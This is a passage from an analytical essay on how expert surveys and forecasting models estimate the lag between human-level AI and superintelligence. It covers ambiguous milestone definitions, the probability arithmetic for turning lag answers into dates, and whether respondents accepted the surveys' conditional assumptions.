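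Someone who accepts both of the 2023 aggregate dates and expects vastly better machines in 2120 could give very different answers depending on which event they take "that point" to mean. If they count from 2047, when machines can do every task, the lag is 73 years and the chance of superintelligence within 30 years is close to zero. If they count from full automation of labor in 2116, the lag is 4 years and the chance within 30 years is close to 100 percent.

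The question itself encourages a mixture of the two, because HLMI is about tasks and the end point is about professions. Someone who thinks machines will need another 69 years to get from every task to every occupation can't also think it likely that machines will be vastly better at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Yet the median respondent to the lag question gave that a 60 percent chance. Separate groups gave the dates for HLMI and FAOL, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but the three results are hard to fit into one view of the future. Most people who answered the lag question probably thought the two events would be much closer together than the FAOL dates imply.

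AI Impacts has released the anonymized answers from 2023. An analyst could check whether any of the 282 people who answered the lag question had earlier forecast when FAOL would arrive, and whether they gave shorter lags than people who had forecast HLMI. Their lags should be shorter if people carry their picture of human-level AI from one question to the next.

### Which professions, and how many machines

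Müller and Bostrom's respondents could add comments to their answers, and several objected to the definition of HLMI. PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* preserves them.

One anonymous respondent pointed out that how hard it is for a machine to do "most" human professions depends on how human work is divided up. If "researcher" is a single profession, a machine that can't do research fails at only one. If the list has hundreds of entries such as "nuclear fission researcher", the same machine fails at hundreds. The respondent thought that, under some ways of counting, machines might already have reached the target, in which case the lag would have started before the survey was sent out.

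Müller and Bostrom later regretted that "most" could mean either most professions or the professions that most working people do. If a country had a thousand professions and a hundred of them employed more than half the workforce, a machine that mastered only those hundred would qualify under the second reading but would need to master 401 more to qualify under the first.

The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer said he didn't know what "most human professions" meant, since people keep creating new ones and the list will have changed completely by the time anything like HLMI exists. Machines may cause some of this change themselves. Another respondent passed on Peter Gacs's prediction that people will come to regard any task that machines take over as unworthy of humans. If so, the list will always consist of professions that machines can't do, and the starting milestone will keep moving away. ESPAI's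 definition of HLMI avoids part of this problem because it doesn't involve counting professions.

The respondents also disagreed about whether one machine has to do everything. The anonymous respondent asked whether a system built for a single profession would count, or whether it had to be a general system that could learn a profession from the kind of teaching people get. J. Mark Bishop thought machines might reach human level separately in several narrow fields, but that this would not imply that one system would ever cover most professions at once. He thought putting narrow systems side by side would not produce a general one.

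The 2012 definition is stricter than ESPAI's in requiring a single machine "that can carry out most human professions". ESPAI's refers to "unaided machines", so many specialised machines could satisfy it together. If specialised machines cover every task before any general system can do most professions, ESPAI's HLMI comes first, and the lag to superintelligence is shorter when measured from the 2012 milestone. Which definition is harder to meet therefore depends on what kind of AI is developed.

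People who picture different kinds of human-level AI may also have different reasons to expect a long or short lag, beyond any difference in when they start counting. A general system that improves may get better at all its professions together, whereas somebody has to improve a thousand specialised machines one by one. But if one of those machines is a very good AI researcher, it might do that work itself.

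### The starting milestone in 2026

In 2012 the start of human-level AI was mostly a question about the future, but some people now think it has begun. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hinted that the company's newly released model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the start of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Whether he is right depends heavily on the definition. Someone could argue that Astra meets the 2012 definition, particularly if the list of professions favours office work. It doesn't come close to meeting ESPAI's, if only because a model without a robot body can't do physical work such as wiring a house.

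The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions on AGI. In late July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second date is later partly because that question's stricter definition requires the system to physically assemble a complicated model car. The dates are a little over four years apart, so if a survey asked about superintelligence "within two years of AGI" without choosing between these definitions, the question could refer to either of two periods that don't overlap.

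Working researchers are divided too. In the first days of October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. The results appear in Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Such a system already exists according to 22.3 percent of respondents, while 24.3 percent expected one within two years and 3.9 percent thought it impossible. The definition leaves out price and physical work, so it sets a much lower bar than ESPAI's. The poll is small and is weak evidence about researchers in general, but its respondents disagreed widely.

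If these 103 people answered a lag question that used the poll's definition, about 23 would place the start of the lag in the past. They might disagree on the date, and for anyone who dates AGI to 2024 or earlier, the two-year period has already ended. About six people in the poll said that superintelligence also exists. For them the lag is over, so the only consistent answer to the 30-year part of the question is 100 percent.

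## Turning lag answers into calendar dates

A lag answer contains no year. To get one, an analyst has to combine it with a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. For every year in which HLMI might come, the analyst multiplies the chance that it comes then by the chance that superintelligence follows in the time that remains, and adds up the products:

P(superintelligence by year t) = sum, over every year h up to t, of P(HLMI arrives in year h) × P(lag ≤ t − h)

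Suppose HLMI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and a 70 percent chance of arriving in 2050. Suppose also that the lag has a 20 percent chance of being at most 10 years and a 75 percent chance of being at most 30 years. By 2060, 30 years will have passed since HLMI in the first case and 10 years in the second, so the probability that superintelligence has arrived is 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.365.

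The result is an unconditional forecast, which no longer assumes that HLMI will exist. Any probability someone gives to HLMI never arriving is not assigned to any year h, so it adds nothing to the sum.

### The 2012 answers worked through

The median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey give HLMI a 10 percent chance of existing by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. They give the lag a 10 percent chance of being at most 2 years and a 75 percent chance of being at most 30. For now, this section treats these as the views of one person who also thinks the lag doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

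Even without any assumption about what happens between these points, the answers limit the chance of superintelligence by 2070:

- At the low end, the 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2040 leaves at least 30 years, and the lag fits into 30 years with a probability of 75 percent. That gives 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent. Nothing else has to count, because the next 40 percent of the HLMI probability could all fall between 2071 and 2075.
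- At the high end, HLMI might come slightly before 2040 in the early half of cases, and every lag longer than 30 years might end in the 31st. Those cases then contribute the full 50 percent. The next 40 percent might all fall in 2041, which leaves 29 years and a chance of at most 75 percent that the lag fits. That adds 0.4 × 0.75 = 30 percent, for a total of 80.

So the answers alone support only a probability between 37.5 and 80 percent by 2070. ESPAI's 2023 figures were a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 60 percent chance of a lag of 30 years or less. The same reasoning then gives a probability between 30 and 80 percent by 2077.

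Getting a narrower answer requires fitting a curve through the points. Two common choices for waiting times are the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lag follows a bell curve, and the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the time until a part fails. Each has two adjustable numbers, so exactly one curve of each kind passes through the two lag answers. In the table, Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve.

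| Step | Lognormal lag | Weibull lag |
|---|---|---|
| P(lag ≤ x years) | Φ((ln x − μ) / σ) | 1 − exp(−(x / λ)^k) |
| Fit to 10% at 2 years and 75% at 30 | μ = 2.467, σ = 1.384 | k = 0.952, λ = 21.3 |
| Median lag | e^μ = 11.8 years | λ × (ln 2)^(1/k) = 14.5 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 45% | 39% |
| Chance within 50 years | 85% | 90% |

The HLMI answers also need a curve. The simplest one spreads the probability evenly between the known points: 10 percent over 2012 to 2022, 40 percent over 2022 to 2040, and 40 percent over 2040 to 2075. The next table shows the resulting chance of superintelligence by 2063. The "lag fits" columns give the chance that superintelligence follows HLMI by 2063, averaged over the years in each row.

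| HLMI arrives | Probability | Years left | Lag fits (lognormal) | Product | Lag fits (Weibull) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2022 | 10% | 41 to 51 | 83.7% | 8.4% | 87.4% | 8.7% |
| 2022 to 2040 | 40% | 23 to 41 | 76.0% | 30.4% | 76.5% | 30.6% |
| 2040 to 2063 | 26.3% | 0 to 23 | 44.0% | 11.6% | 39.6% | 10.4% |
| After 2063 or never | 23.7% | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 50% | | 50% |

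The 26.3 percent in the third row is 40% × 23/35, because it covers 23 of the 35 years between 2040 and 2075. Both lag curves give a median date for superintelligence within half a year of 2063 and a 58 percent chance of it by 2070.

That agreement comes partly from the even spread they share. A smooth curve for HLMI would put more of the later 40 percent in the years just after 2040. For example, a lognormal curve starting in 2012 can match the 50 and 90 percent points exactly, though it reaches 10 percent in 2024 instead of 2022. Combined with the lognormal lag, it gives an earlier median date for superintelligence, about 2059. The choice of HLMI curve therefore matters more here than the choice of lag curve, and a date calculated from these answers could easily be off by several years.

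### Why the medians don't add up

Adding the median lag to the median HLMI date is quick, but it can give too early a median date for superintelligence. With the lognormal lag, the sum is 2040 + 12 = 2052, and the chance of superintelligence by then is only 38 percent in the calculation above. Even with the smooth HLMI curve, the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until 2059.

The sum of the two medians is too early because each wait can run over by more than it can fall short. The 10 percent point for HLMI is 18 years before the median, and the 90 percent point is 35 years after it. The lag can be at most 12 years shorter than its median, since it can't be less than zero, but it has a one in four chance of being at least 18 years longer. These long overruns push the median of the total wait later than the sum of the two medians.

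Adding the most likely values is even worse. The most likely lag, at the peak of the lognormal curve, is under two years. Someone who builds a scenario by always choosing the most likely next step will usually end up with a date that is too early, because each step leaves out a long tail of delays.

The mean wait for human-level AI and the mean lag after it can be added whether or not the two are related, but the surveys don't provide the means needed. The mean of 2081 that Müller and Bostrom report is an average of different people's 50 percent years, not the mean of any one person's forecast. The mean lag also depends on the part of the curve that the survey questions didn't cover. The lognormal and the Weibull pass through the same two answers, but the mean lag is 31 years for the first and 22 for the second.

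### Whose answers go into the sum

The worked example treats five medians as one person's views, but they may come from five different people. The calculation is meaningful only if the analyst does it for each respondent and then summarises the results, because using the group's summary figures loses any connection between a person's HLMI date and their lag.

Suppose one respondent gives HLMI a 90 percent chance of existing by 2040 and superintelligence a 90 percent chance of following within 30 years, while another puts both at 10 percent. Multiplying the average answers gives a 25 percent chance of both happening (0.5 × 0.5). Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives 81 percent and 1 percent, which average 41 percent.

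The four groups in the 2012 survey show the same kind of connection. The AGI conference group, which gave the highest probability of superintelligence within 30 years, also expected HLMI earliest, with a median 50 percent year of 2040. The EETN and TOP100 groups gave the lowest probabilities and had the latest median, 2050. The PT-AI group was between them on both questions.

With a lognormal lag and evenly spread HLMI dates, the AGI group's medians imply about a 77 percent chance of superintelligence by 2070, and the TOP100 group's imply 36 percent. The pooled medians imply 58 percent, which describes neither group. All three figures are based on medians, but Müller and Bostrom say their website provides the raw data, so an analyst could repeat the calculation for each respondent.

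AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that ESPAI's aggregate HLMI date is the year in which the average of all the individual curves reaches 50 percent. The published lag figures are medians, so a date that combines the two mixes different ways of summarising the sample. The mean lag answers would match the averaged HLMI curve. A lognormal curve through the 2012 means, 19 and 62 percent, has a median lag of about 15 years, compared with 12 for a curve through the medians.

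### People who answered "never"

The 2012 survey's HLMI years exclude everyone who answered "never". That was 28 people at the 90 percent mark and, according to PT-AI, 7 at the 50 percent mark and 2 at the 10 percent mark. The exclusion seems to apply to the medians as well as the means.

A median should count "never" as later than any year. Including the 7 people who answered "never" for the 50 percent year barely changes its median, because the middle of the full sample is then at about the 52nd percentile of the people who gave a date. Including the 28 who answered "never" for the 90 percent year moves that median further, to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so it is probably later than 2075.

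The published figures don't show how much later. If it were 2090, the median date for superintelligence in the worked example would move from 2063 to about 2067.

Someone who gives HLMI only a 70 percent chance of ever existing would answer "never" at the 90 percent mark. If they also give a 75 percent chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI, their probability of both happening is 0.7 × 0.75 = 52.5 percent. Dropping this person, or fitting a curve that climbs to 100 percent, treats HLMI as certain to arrive eventually, even though they give a 30 percent chance that it never will. The effect is largest for distant years. The example's 2063 estimate uses only the first three quarters of the HLMI probability, so it is the same whether the last 10 percent comes in 2080 or never, but an estimate for 2200 would change a lot.

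If respondents have already let such doubt lower their lag answers, multiplying by the HLMI curve counts it twice.

### Two questions with different assumptions

In both the 2012 survey and ESPAI, the question about HLMI dates includes an instruction to assume undisrupted science, but the lag question does not.

The calculated date therefore assumes no major disruptions before HLMI but leaves unspecified whether any occur afterward. A respondent who expects wars or a collapse of the chip industry should ignore them when dating HLMI, but may include them when estimating the lag. Another may carry over the assumption from the earlier question and ignore them in both estimates. We can't tell from the answers which approach a respondent took.

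To get a forecast for the real world, the analyst has to add the risk of disruption back in. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a disruption that would rule out superintelligence before 2070. The 58 percent from the worked example then falls to 0.8 × 58, or about 46 percent. The 20 percent is invented, and none of these surveys includes a question about it.

The format of the HLMI question can change the date even more. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50 percent point for HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, while people who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away, in 2040. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which produces the published date of 2047.

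If the lag is independent of the HLMI date, moving the whole HLMI curve by 17 years also moves the superintelligence date by 17 years. Question format therefore has a larger effect than the 11-year error from adding medians in the worked example.

Surveys have only asked the lag question with fixed years. If the same effect applies to it, asking respondents how many years it would take for superintelligence to become 50 percent likely would produce shorter lags than those derived from probabilities for 2 and 30 years. An analyst could pair the lag answers with the fixed-years HLMI dates so that both come from the same format, but the resulting dates would not necessarily be more accurate.

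### When the lag depends on the date

So far the calculation has used one lag curve for every HLMI date. The complete formula allows a different one for each year:

P(superintelligence by year t) = sum, over every year h up to t, of P(HLMI arrives in year h) × P(lag ≤ t − h | HLMI arrives in year h)

Surveys ask about the lag without fixing the date of HLMI, so a respondent's answer averages over all the dates they consider possible. Using that average for every date means assuming that the lag is independent of when HLMI arrives.

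Suppose someone thinks AI research is either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, HLMI comes in 2035 and superintelligence 5 years later. If it is hard, HLMI comes in 2070 and superintelligence 40 years later. Their survey answers would give a 50 percent chance to each date and a 50 percent chance to each lag. An analyst who assumed the dates and lags were independent would then give each of the four combinations a 25 percent chance.

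| HLMI | Lag | Superintelligence | This person's probability | Probability under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 5 years | 2040 | 50% | 25% |
| 2035 | 40 years | 2075 | 0% | 25% |
| 2070 | 5 years | 2075 | 0% | 25% |
| 2070 | 40 years | 2110 | 50% | 25% |
| Total by 2080 | | | 50% | 75% |

Assuming independence adds 25 percentage points because it gives weight to two futures that the person doesn't believe in. If the pairing were reversed, with the long lag following an early HLMI and the short lag following a late one, superintelligence would arrive in 2075 either way, and the chance by 2080 would be 100 percent. The survey answers would be the same in all three cases.

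A later HLMI could be followed by a longer or a shorter lag. If progress depends on ideas that are hard to find, or on computing power that grows slowly, the same obstacle delays HLMI and lengthens the lag. But a late HLMI would probably arrive when there are many more computers, so companies could run far more copies of it to work on its successor, which would shorten the lag. Which effect is stronger is an open question, and lag surveys don't contain the information needed to answer it.

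Without the assumption that the lag is independent of when HLMI arrives, the 2012 figures put the probability of superintelligence by 2070 between 25 and 90 percent, rather than between 37.5 and 80 percent. At the low end, all the lags longer than 30 years occur when HLMI arrives by 2040, and they delay superintelligence past 2070 in half of those cases. At the high end, the long lags occur only when HLMI arrives early enough for superintelligence to follow by 2070 anyway, and every late HLMI has a short lag.

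Redoing the calculation for each respondent accounts for the connection between people in the 2012 groups, but each calculation would still have to assume something about the connection within that person's beliefs.

### Forecasters who simulate the whole chain

Some forecasters avoid the problem by modelling the path from today's AI to superintelligence as one process. The AI Futures Project, the group that published the AI 2027 scenario in April 2025, does this with a computer model described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model tracks five milestones:

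- Automated Coder (AC): an AI that can do all the coding at a company trying to build general AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): an AI that can do all of the company's AI research and development, making its human researchers obsolete.
- Superintelligent AI Researcher: an AI that is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the distance between the best and the median researcher.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
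- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice the distance between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each run of the model draws a value for every uncertain quantity, such as how quickly AIs get better at choosing research directions or how much a shortage of computing power slows down experiments. It then calculates when each milestone arrives, and the lag is the difference between two of those dates. After many runs, the forecaster has a distribution for any date or lag. There is no need to assume that dates and lags are independent, because the same drawn values determine both. For example, in a run where computing power grows slowly, coding automation should come late, and if software improvements then peter out, superintelligence is also delayed until more computing power is available.

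Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, used it to estimate a 26 percent chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43 percent chance of doing it in under three. In his own forecast, he raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

| Forecast | Lag runs from | Lag runs to | Earlier point | Later point |
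|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI median, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | machines vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years | 60% within 30 years |
| Lifland's model, 2025 | AC | ASI | 26% within 1 year | 43% within 3 years |
| Lifland's own forecast, 2025 | AC | ASI | 30% within 1 year | 60% within 3 years |

Lifland gives a 60 percent chance to a lag of 3 years or less, while ESPAI's median respondent gives the same chance to a lag of 30 years or less. Yet he starts counting at a much lower milestone, which should make his lag longer. His end point is easier in one respect, because it covers only cognitive tasks, while ESPAI's also covers physical work such as plumbing and surgery. That may explain some of the difference, but hardly a factor of ten. One reason AI Futures gives for not simply relying on the surveys is that most experts don't seem to have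 thought much about forecasting general AI.

The problem with adding medians also appears in the group's own figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation in 2029 and his median lag from there to superintelligence at about one year. His more precise date for coding automation at the time was late 2029, so the sum is late 2030. But AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives December 2030 as his median for TED-AI, a milestone that must come before superintelligence. The figures are rounded, but adding them leaves almost no time between TED-AI and superintelligence.

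According to the same post, setting every quantity in the model to its median and running it once can give a date well away from the median of all the runs. Several newspapers compared such a date with the year the group had earlier called most likely, and reported the difference as a change in the group's views. Those views had changed, but by less than the comparison suggested, because the two dates were different kinds of summary.

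The dates themselves have changed quickly. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April. By August his median was November 2027, Lifland's was January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their 90 percent dates were much further apart, at April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Adding a two-year lag to Lifland's median would hide the one-in-ten chance he gave to coding automation taking more than 44 years.

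In early November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own help. After this report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in their latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then. All of them now expect SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

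They reached these figures using several simple extrapolations and by keeping only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. Those runs had a median SAR date of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the speed-up in May 2026 to have been 1.2, because that value implied slower growth up to that point than in most of the runs they had kept.

Filtering can change the expected date and the expected lag together, since the runs that survive tend to be fast throughout. The survey formula can't do this. ESPAI's HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 while the lag medians stayed the same, so the formula puts superintelligence about 13 years earlier, with the same lag after HLMI. Whether that is a weakness depends on whether the speed of progress before human-level AI is a guide to the speed after it. In the AI Futures model it is, at least in part,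 because the same research process drives both.

A forecast that simulates a series of milestones is only as reliable as the evidence for the early ones. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the estimate that changed the forecast most. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AIs completing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts predict, and that the gap is growing. The blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

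The August dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These assumptions cover the whole chain, which is more consistent than in the surveys, which assume undisrupted science only for HLMI. A reader who wants a real-world date still has to make the same kind of correction. For example, a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that pushed TED-AI past the end of 2027 would lower the range from 35–65 percent to 26–49 percent.

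## Checking whether respondents accepted the assumption

An analyst turns a lag answer into a date by multiplying it by the probability that HLMI arrives. This is correct only if respondents set aside their doubts about HLMI when answering the lag question, as instructed. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor AI Impacts included a question to check this. The limited evidence comes from respondents' comments and patterns in the published figures. Psychology experiments on how people reason with "if" add a little.

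### Three readings of one question

Someone reading a lag question quickly could answer any of these:

- The intended reading: suppose HLMI exists. How likely is superintelligence within 30 years of its arrival?
- The joint reading: how likely is it that HLMI will come and that superintelligence will follow within 30 years?
- The from-now reading: how likely is superintelligence within 30 years of today?

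A hypothetical respondent gives HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing and expects it in exactly 20 years if it comes at all. If HLMI arrives, she thinks superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of following within 2 years, 40 percent within 10 and 75 percent within 30.

| Reading | Answer for 2 years | Answer for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 10% | 75% |
| Joint | 8% | 60% |
| From now | 0% | 32% |

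The joint answers are 80 percent of the intended ones. If respondents count the 30 years from now, only 10 are left after HLMI arrives, so the answer is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 percent.

The 2-year answers are weak evidence of whether people used the joint reading, because most people would round 8 percent to 10. The 30-year answers are more useful.

The published figures count against the from-now reading. Machines vastly better than people at all professions would also meet ESPAI's definition of HLMI, or come very close, so the chance of having them by a given year can't be much higher than the chance of HLMI by that year. In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 40 percent by 2052, 30 years after the survey. The median answer to the 30-year part of the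 lag question was 60 percent. If most respondents had been thinking of 2052, they would have been giving superintelligence a higher chance than HLMI by the same year.

Comparing the 2022 and 2023 surveys also suggests that respondents accepted the assumption. The 50 percent date for HLMI moved up to 2047, so the chance of HLMI within 30 years of the survey rose from about 40 percent to more than 50. If respondents had counted the 30 years from the survey date instead of from HLMI, their answers should have risen by a similar amount, but the 30-year median stayed at 60 percent. With 371 answers in 2022 and 282 in 2023, chance alone would typically move the difference between the medians by about 4 points, so a 10-point rise would probably have been visible.

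This makes it unlikely that most respondents counted from the day of the survey, but a minority could have. If one person in five did, the median would have risen by only a couple of points. The check is also rough, because it compares an average of many people's HLMI curves with the median lag answer of a different group.

The stable medians are much weaker evidence about the joint reading, because respondents can come to expect HLMI sooner without becoming more confident that it will ever exist. Suppose someone gave HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing in both years and would have answered 75 percent if they had accepted the assumption. If they wrongly included their doubt about HLMI, they would have answered 60 percent both times. Even if the arrival of ChatGPT had raised the 80 percent to 85, their answer would have risen only from 60 to 64, which is no more than the chance error.

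### Folded-in doubt

Folded-in doubt is a respondent's doubt that HLMI will ever exist, wrongly included in the answer to a question that says to assume it. Write h for the person's probability that HLMI ever exists and c for their probability that superintelligence follows within 30 years if it does. Then:

- the answer the survey wants is c
- the folded answer is h × c
- an analyst who takes the folded answer for c and multiplies it by the chance of HLMI gets h × h × c

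If h, the chance of human-level AI, is 80 percent and c, the chance that superintelligence follows it, is 75 percent, a respondent who accepts the assumption that human-level AI exists will answer 75 percent. A respondent who doesn't accept it will answer 60 percent, which is the chance that both things happen and the figure the analyst is trying to calculate. If the analyst multiplies that answer by h again, the result is 48 percent, which is too low.

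| Chance that HLMI ever exists | Intended answer | Folded answer | After the analyst multiplies again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 71% | 68% |
| 80% | 75% | 60% | 48% |
| 50% | 75% | 38% | 19% |
| 20% | 75% | 15% | 3% |

The error is small for people who are nearly sure that HLMI will come and very large for sceptics.

An analyst who knew that someone had folded in their doubt could recover c by dividing the answer by h. But if the person had followed the instructions, dividing by an h of 80 percent would turn a correct 75 percent into 94. The analyst can't tell the two cases apart from the answer alone, because an answer of 60 percent could come from someone who followed the instructions and believes 60 percent, or from someone who believes 75 percent and folded in a 20 percent doubt.

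In a group, some people may fold and others not. If a share s of the respondents fold, and all of them hold the same beliefs, then:

mean answer = c × (1 − s × (1 − h))

If half of them multiply the 80 and 75 percent together as before, the mean answer falls from 75 to 67.5 percent. In this artificial group, the median would stay at 75 percent until more than half the people did this, and would then drop to 60. Answers in a real sample are spread out, so the median would fall gradually, much as the mean does.

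This can happen without respondents doing any multiplication. Someone who doubts the idea of HLMI may feel uneasy typing a high number next to the word "superintelligence" and choose a lower one.

### What the doubters did in 2012

At least one respondent to the 2012 survey, J. Mark Bishop, let his doubt that one system would ever cover most professions affect his answers. In the comment that PT-AI published, he wrote that this "forces an answer" of "never" to the question about when HLMI would exist, and of "zero" to the lag question.

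Bishop's zero is the extreme case of a respondent including doubt about HLMI in the answer. If h is 0, then h × c is 0 whatever c is. The conditional probability is undefined, not zero, because calculating it would mean dividing 0 by 0. So Bishop had no correct answer unless he set aside the argument that made him think HLMI impossible.

Tom Ziemke objected that most of the questionnaire made sense only for people who believed HLMI was possible. He found it odd that the lag question forced "non-believers" to assume that HLMI would exist, and he asked whether this wouldn't make the answers very difficult to interpret. He also wanted the first question, about which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, to include the answer "I doubt that the aim will ever be achieved". Bridget Cooper also complained that the questions were "full of assumptions".

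Other commenters had similar doubts but didn't say how they handled the assumption. C. D. Spyropoulos did not believe that a digital machine could combine many different human abilities at the same time. An anonymous respondent thought AI would "go nowhere worthy" until researchers took account of the objections of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI. The comments appear without their writers' estimates, so we can't tell whether these people also chose zero.

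Dreyfus refused to answer, telling Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and that even writing one was a waste of time. They quote this as characteristic of people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea. If many such people didn't respond, the survey probably overstated how likely experts as a whole thought HLMI was. But their absence may also have left the lag answers closer to the conditional probabilities that Müller and Bostrom wanted, because they were the people with the most doubt about HLMI to include in their answers.

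### How much doubt there was to fold

The "never" boxes in the question about HLMI dates put limits on how much doubt the 2012 respondents had. Someone who ticked "never" for the 90 percent mark but gave a year for the 50 percent mark must think the chance of HLMI ever existing is somewhere between 50 and 90 percent. The counts were 28, 7 and 2 at the 90, 50 and 10 percent marks. If everyone who ticked the box at a lower mark also ticked it at the higher ones, and everyone else gave a year, the 170 replies divide like this:

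| Chance that HLMI ever exists | Replies |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | 142 |
| 50% to 90% | 21 |
| 10% to 50% | 5 |
| Less than 10% | 2 |

Putting everyone at the bottom of their range gives an average probability of 81.6 percent that HLMI will ever exist, and putting everyone at the top gives 96.2 percent. The question asked respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

The average answer to the 30-year part of the lag question was 62 percent. If every respondent had lowered their answer to account for doubt that human-level AI will ever exist, and if those doubts were unrelated to their views on the lag, the true average would be between 62 / 0.962 = 64 percent and 62 / 0.816 = 76 percent.

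Bishop's way of answering would lower the average more per person, since he went to zero instead of lowering his answer in proportion. If all 28 people who ticked "never" at the 90 percent mark had entered zero, the average of the other 142 would be 62 × 170 / 142 = 74 percent. If only the 7 who ticked it at the 50 percent mark had, the average of the rest would be 65 percent. On either account, non-acceptance could have lowered the 2012 average by between 2 and 14 points. The upper end of that range requires every doubter to have misapplied the instruction, which seems unlikely.

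More respondents may have doubted that HLMI would ever arrive than the "never" boxes show. In the article's question about research approaches, 17.8 percent of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 2 people ticked "never" for a 10 percent chance of HLMI. Unless they skipped the dates, nearly all of the 30 must have named a year by which HLMI would be 10 percent likely, shortly after saying that nothing would ever contribute to it. Perhaps they meant that none of the listed methods would be enough, or perhaps the table contains a mistake. They may also have been non-believers who answered the later questions to be cooperative, in which case those answers may not reflect anything they believe.

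The anonymous individual answers, which Müller and Bostrom say they put on the survey's website, would settle part of this. The most useful table, which their article doesn't include, would compare each person's 30-year answer with their "never" boxes. A cluster of zeros among the 28 would mean that Bishop's approach was common. Lower but non-zero answers would be harder to interpret, because they could come from folding or from people who think intelligence is hard to build and therefore both doubt HLMI and sincerely expect a long lag. Folding should lower the answers of people with an h below 50 percent much more than those of people with an h near 90, but 7 people are too few to show that reliably.

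### What question testing can catch

AI Impacts did more to find out how people understood its questions than Müller and Bostrom report doing. According to its *FAQ* on survey methods, the team asked test respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer. This is a good way to catch people who fold doubt about the assumption into their answers, because they would probably say something like "well, I'm not sure that will ever happen, so…".

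AI Impacts hasn't published what the test respondents said about the lag question. Grace and colleagues mention interviews with AI researchers and students only in connection with new questions, and the lag question dates from 2016. The testing also didn't prevent the gap of several decades between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, which the survey team suspects may come partly from misreadings.

The rules for removing bad answers help even less. In 2023 the team removed answers from 206 people, about 7 percent of those who forecast milestones, because they gave a lower probability for a later date than for an earlier one. It removed more answers from 67 of them because their probabilities added up to 100, which suggested that they were dividing the probability among the dates instead of giving a running total. It removed no answers to the lag question because none were invalid.

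An answer lowered to reflect doubt about the assumption still looks valid. A reader who sees "60 percent" can't tell that the respondent should have entered 75. An answer that splits 100 percent between the two periods, such as 20 percent for 2 years and 80 percent for 30, also looks valid because the figure for the longer period is higher, as it should be.

Another set of questions in the same survey shows that the absence of invalid answers means little. AI Impacts asked people to imagine that AI research had received only half as much of some input over the past decade, such as funding or researchers' effort, and to say how much less progress there would have been. Like the lag question, these questions depend on respondents accepting a premise and reasoning from it. They received no invalid answers either, but Grace and colleagues report in their preprint that many more answers were 0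 or 100 percent than they expected, and they suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

Skipped questions aren't much evidence either. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw one of the main questions in 2023 answered it, and 90 percent answered even the most-skipped one. So either few researchers thought HLMI impossible, or most of those who did still entered numbers for questions that assumed it. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human machines would arrive, so many were probably considering the matter for the first time, in a survey that takes about 15 minutes.

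### Comparing answers with and without the assumption

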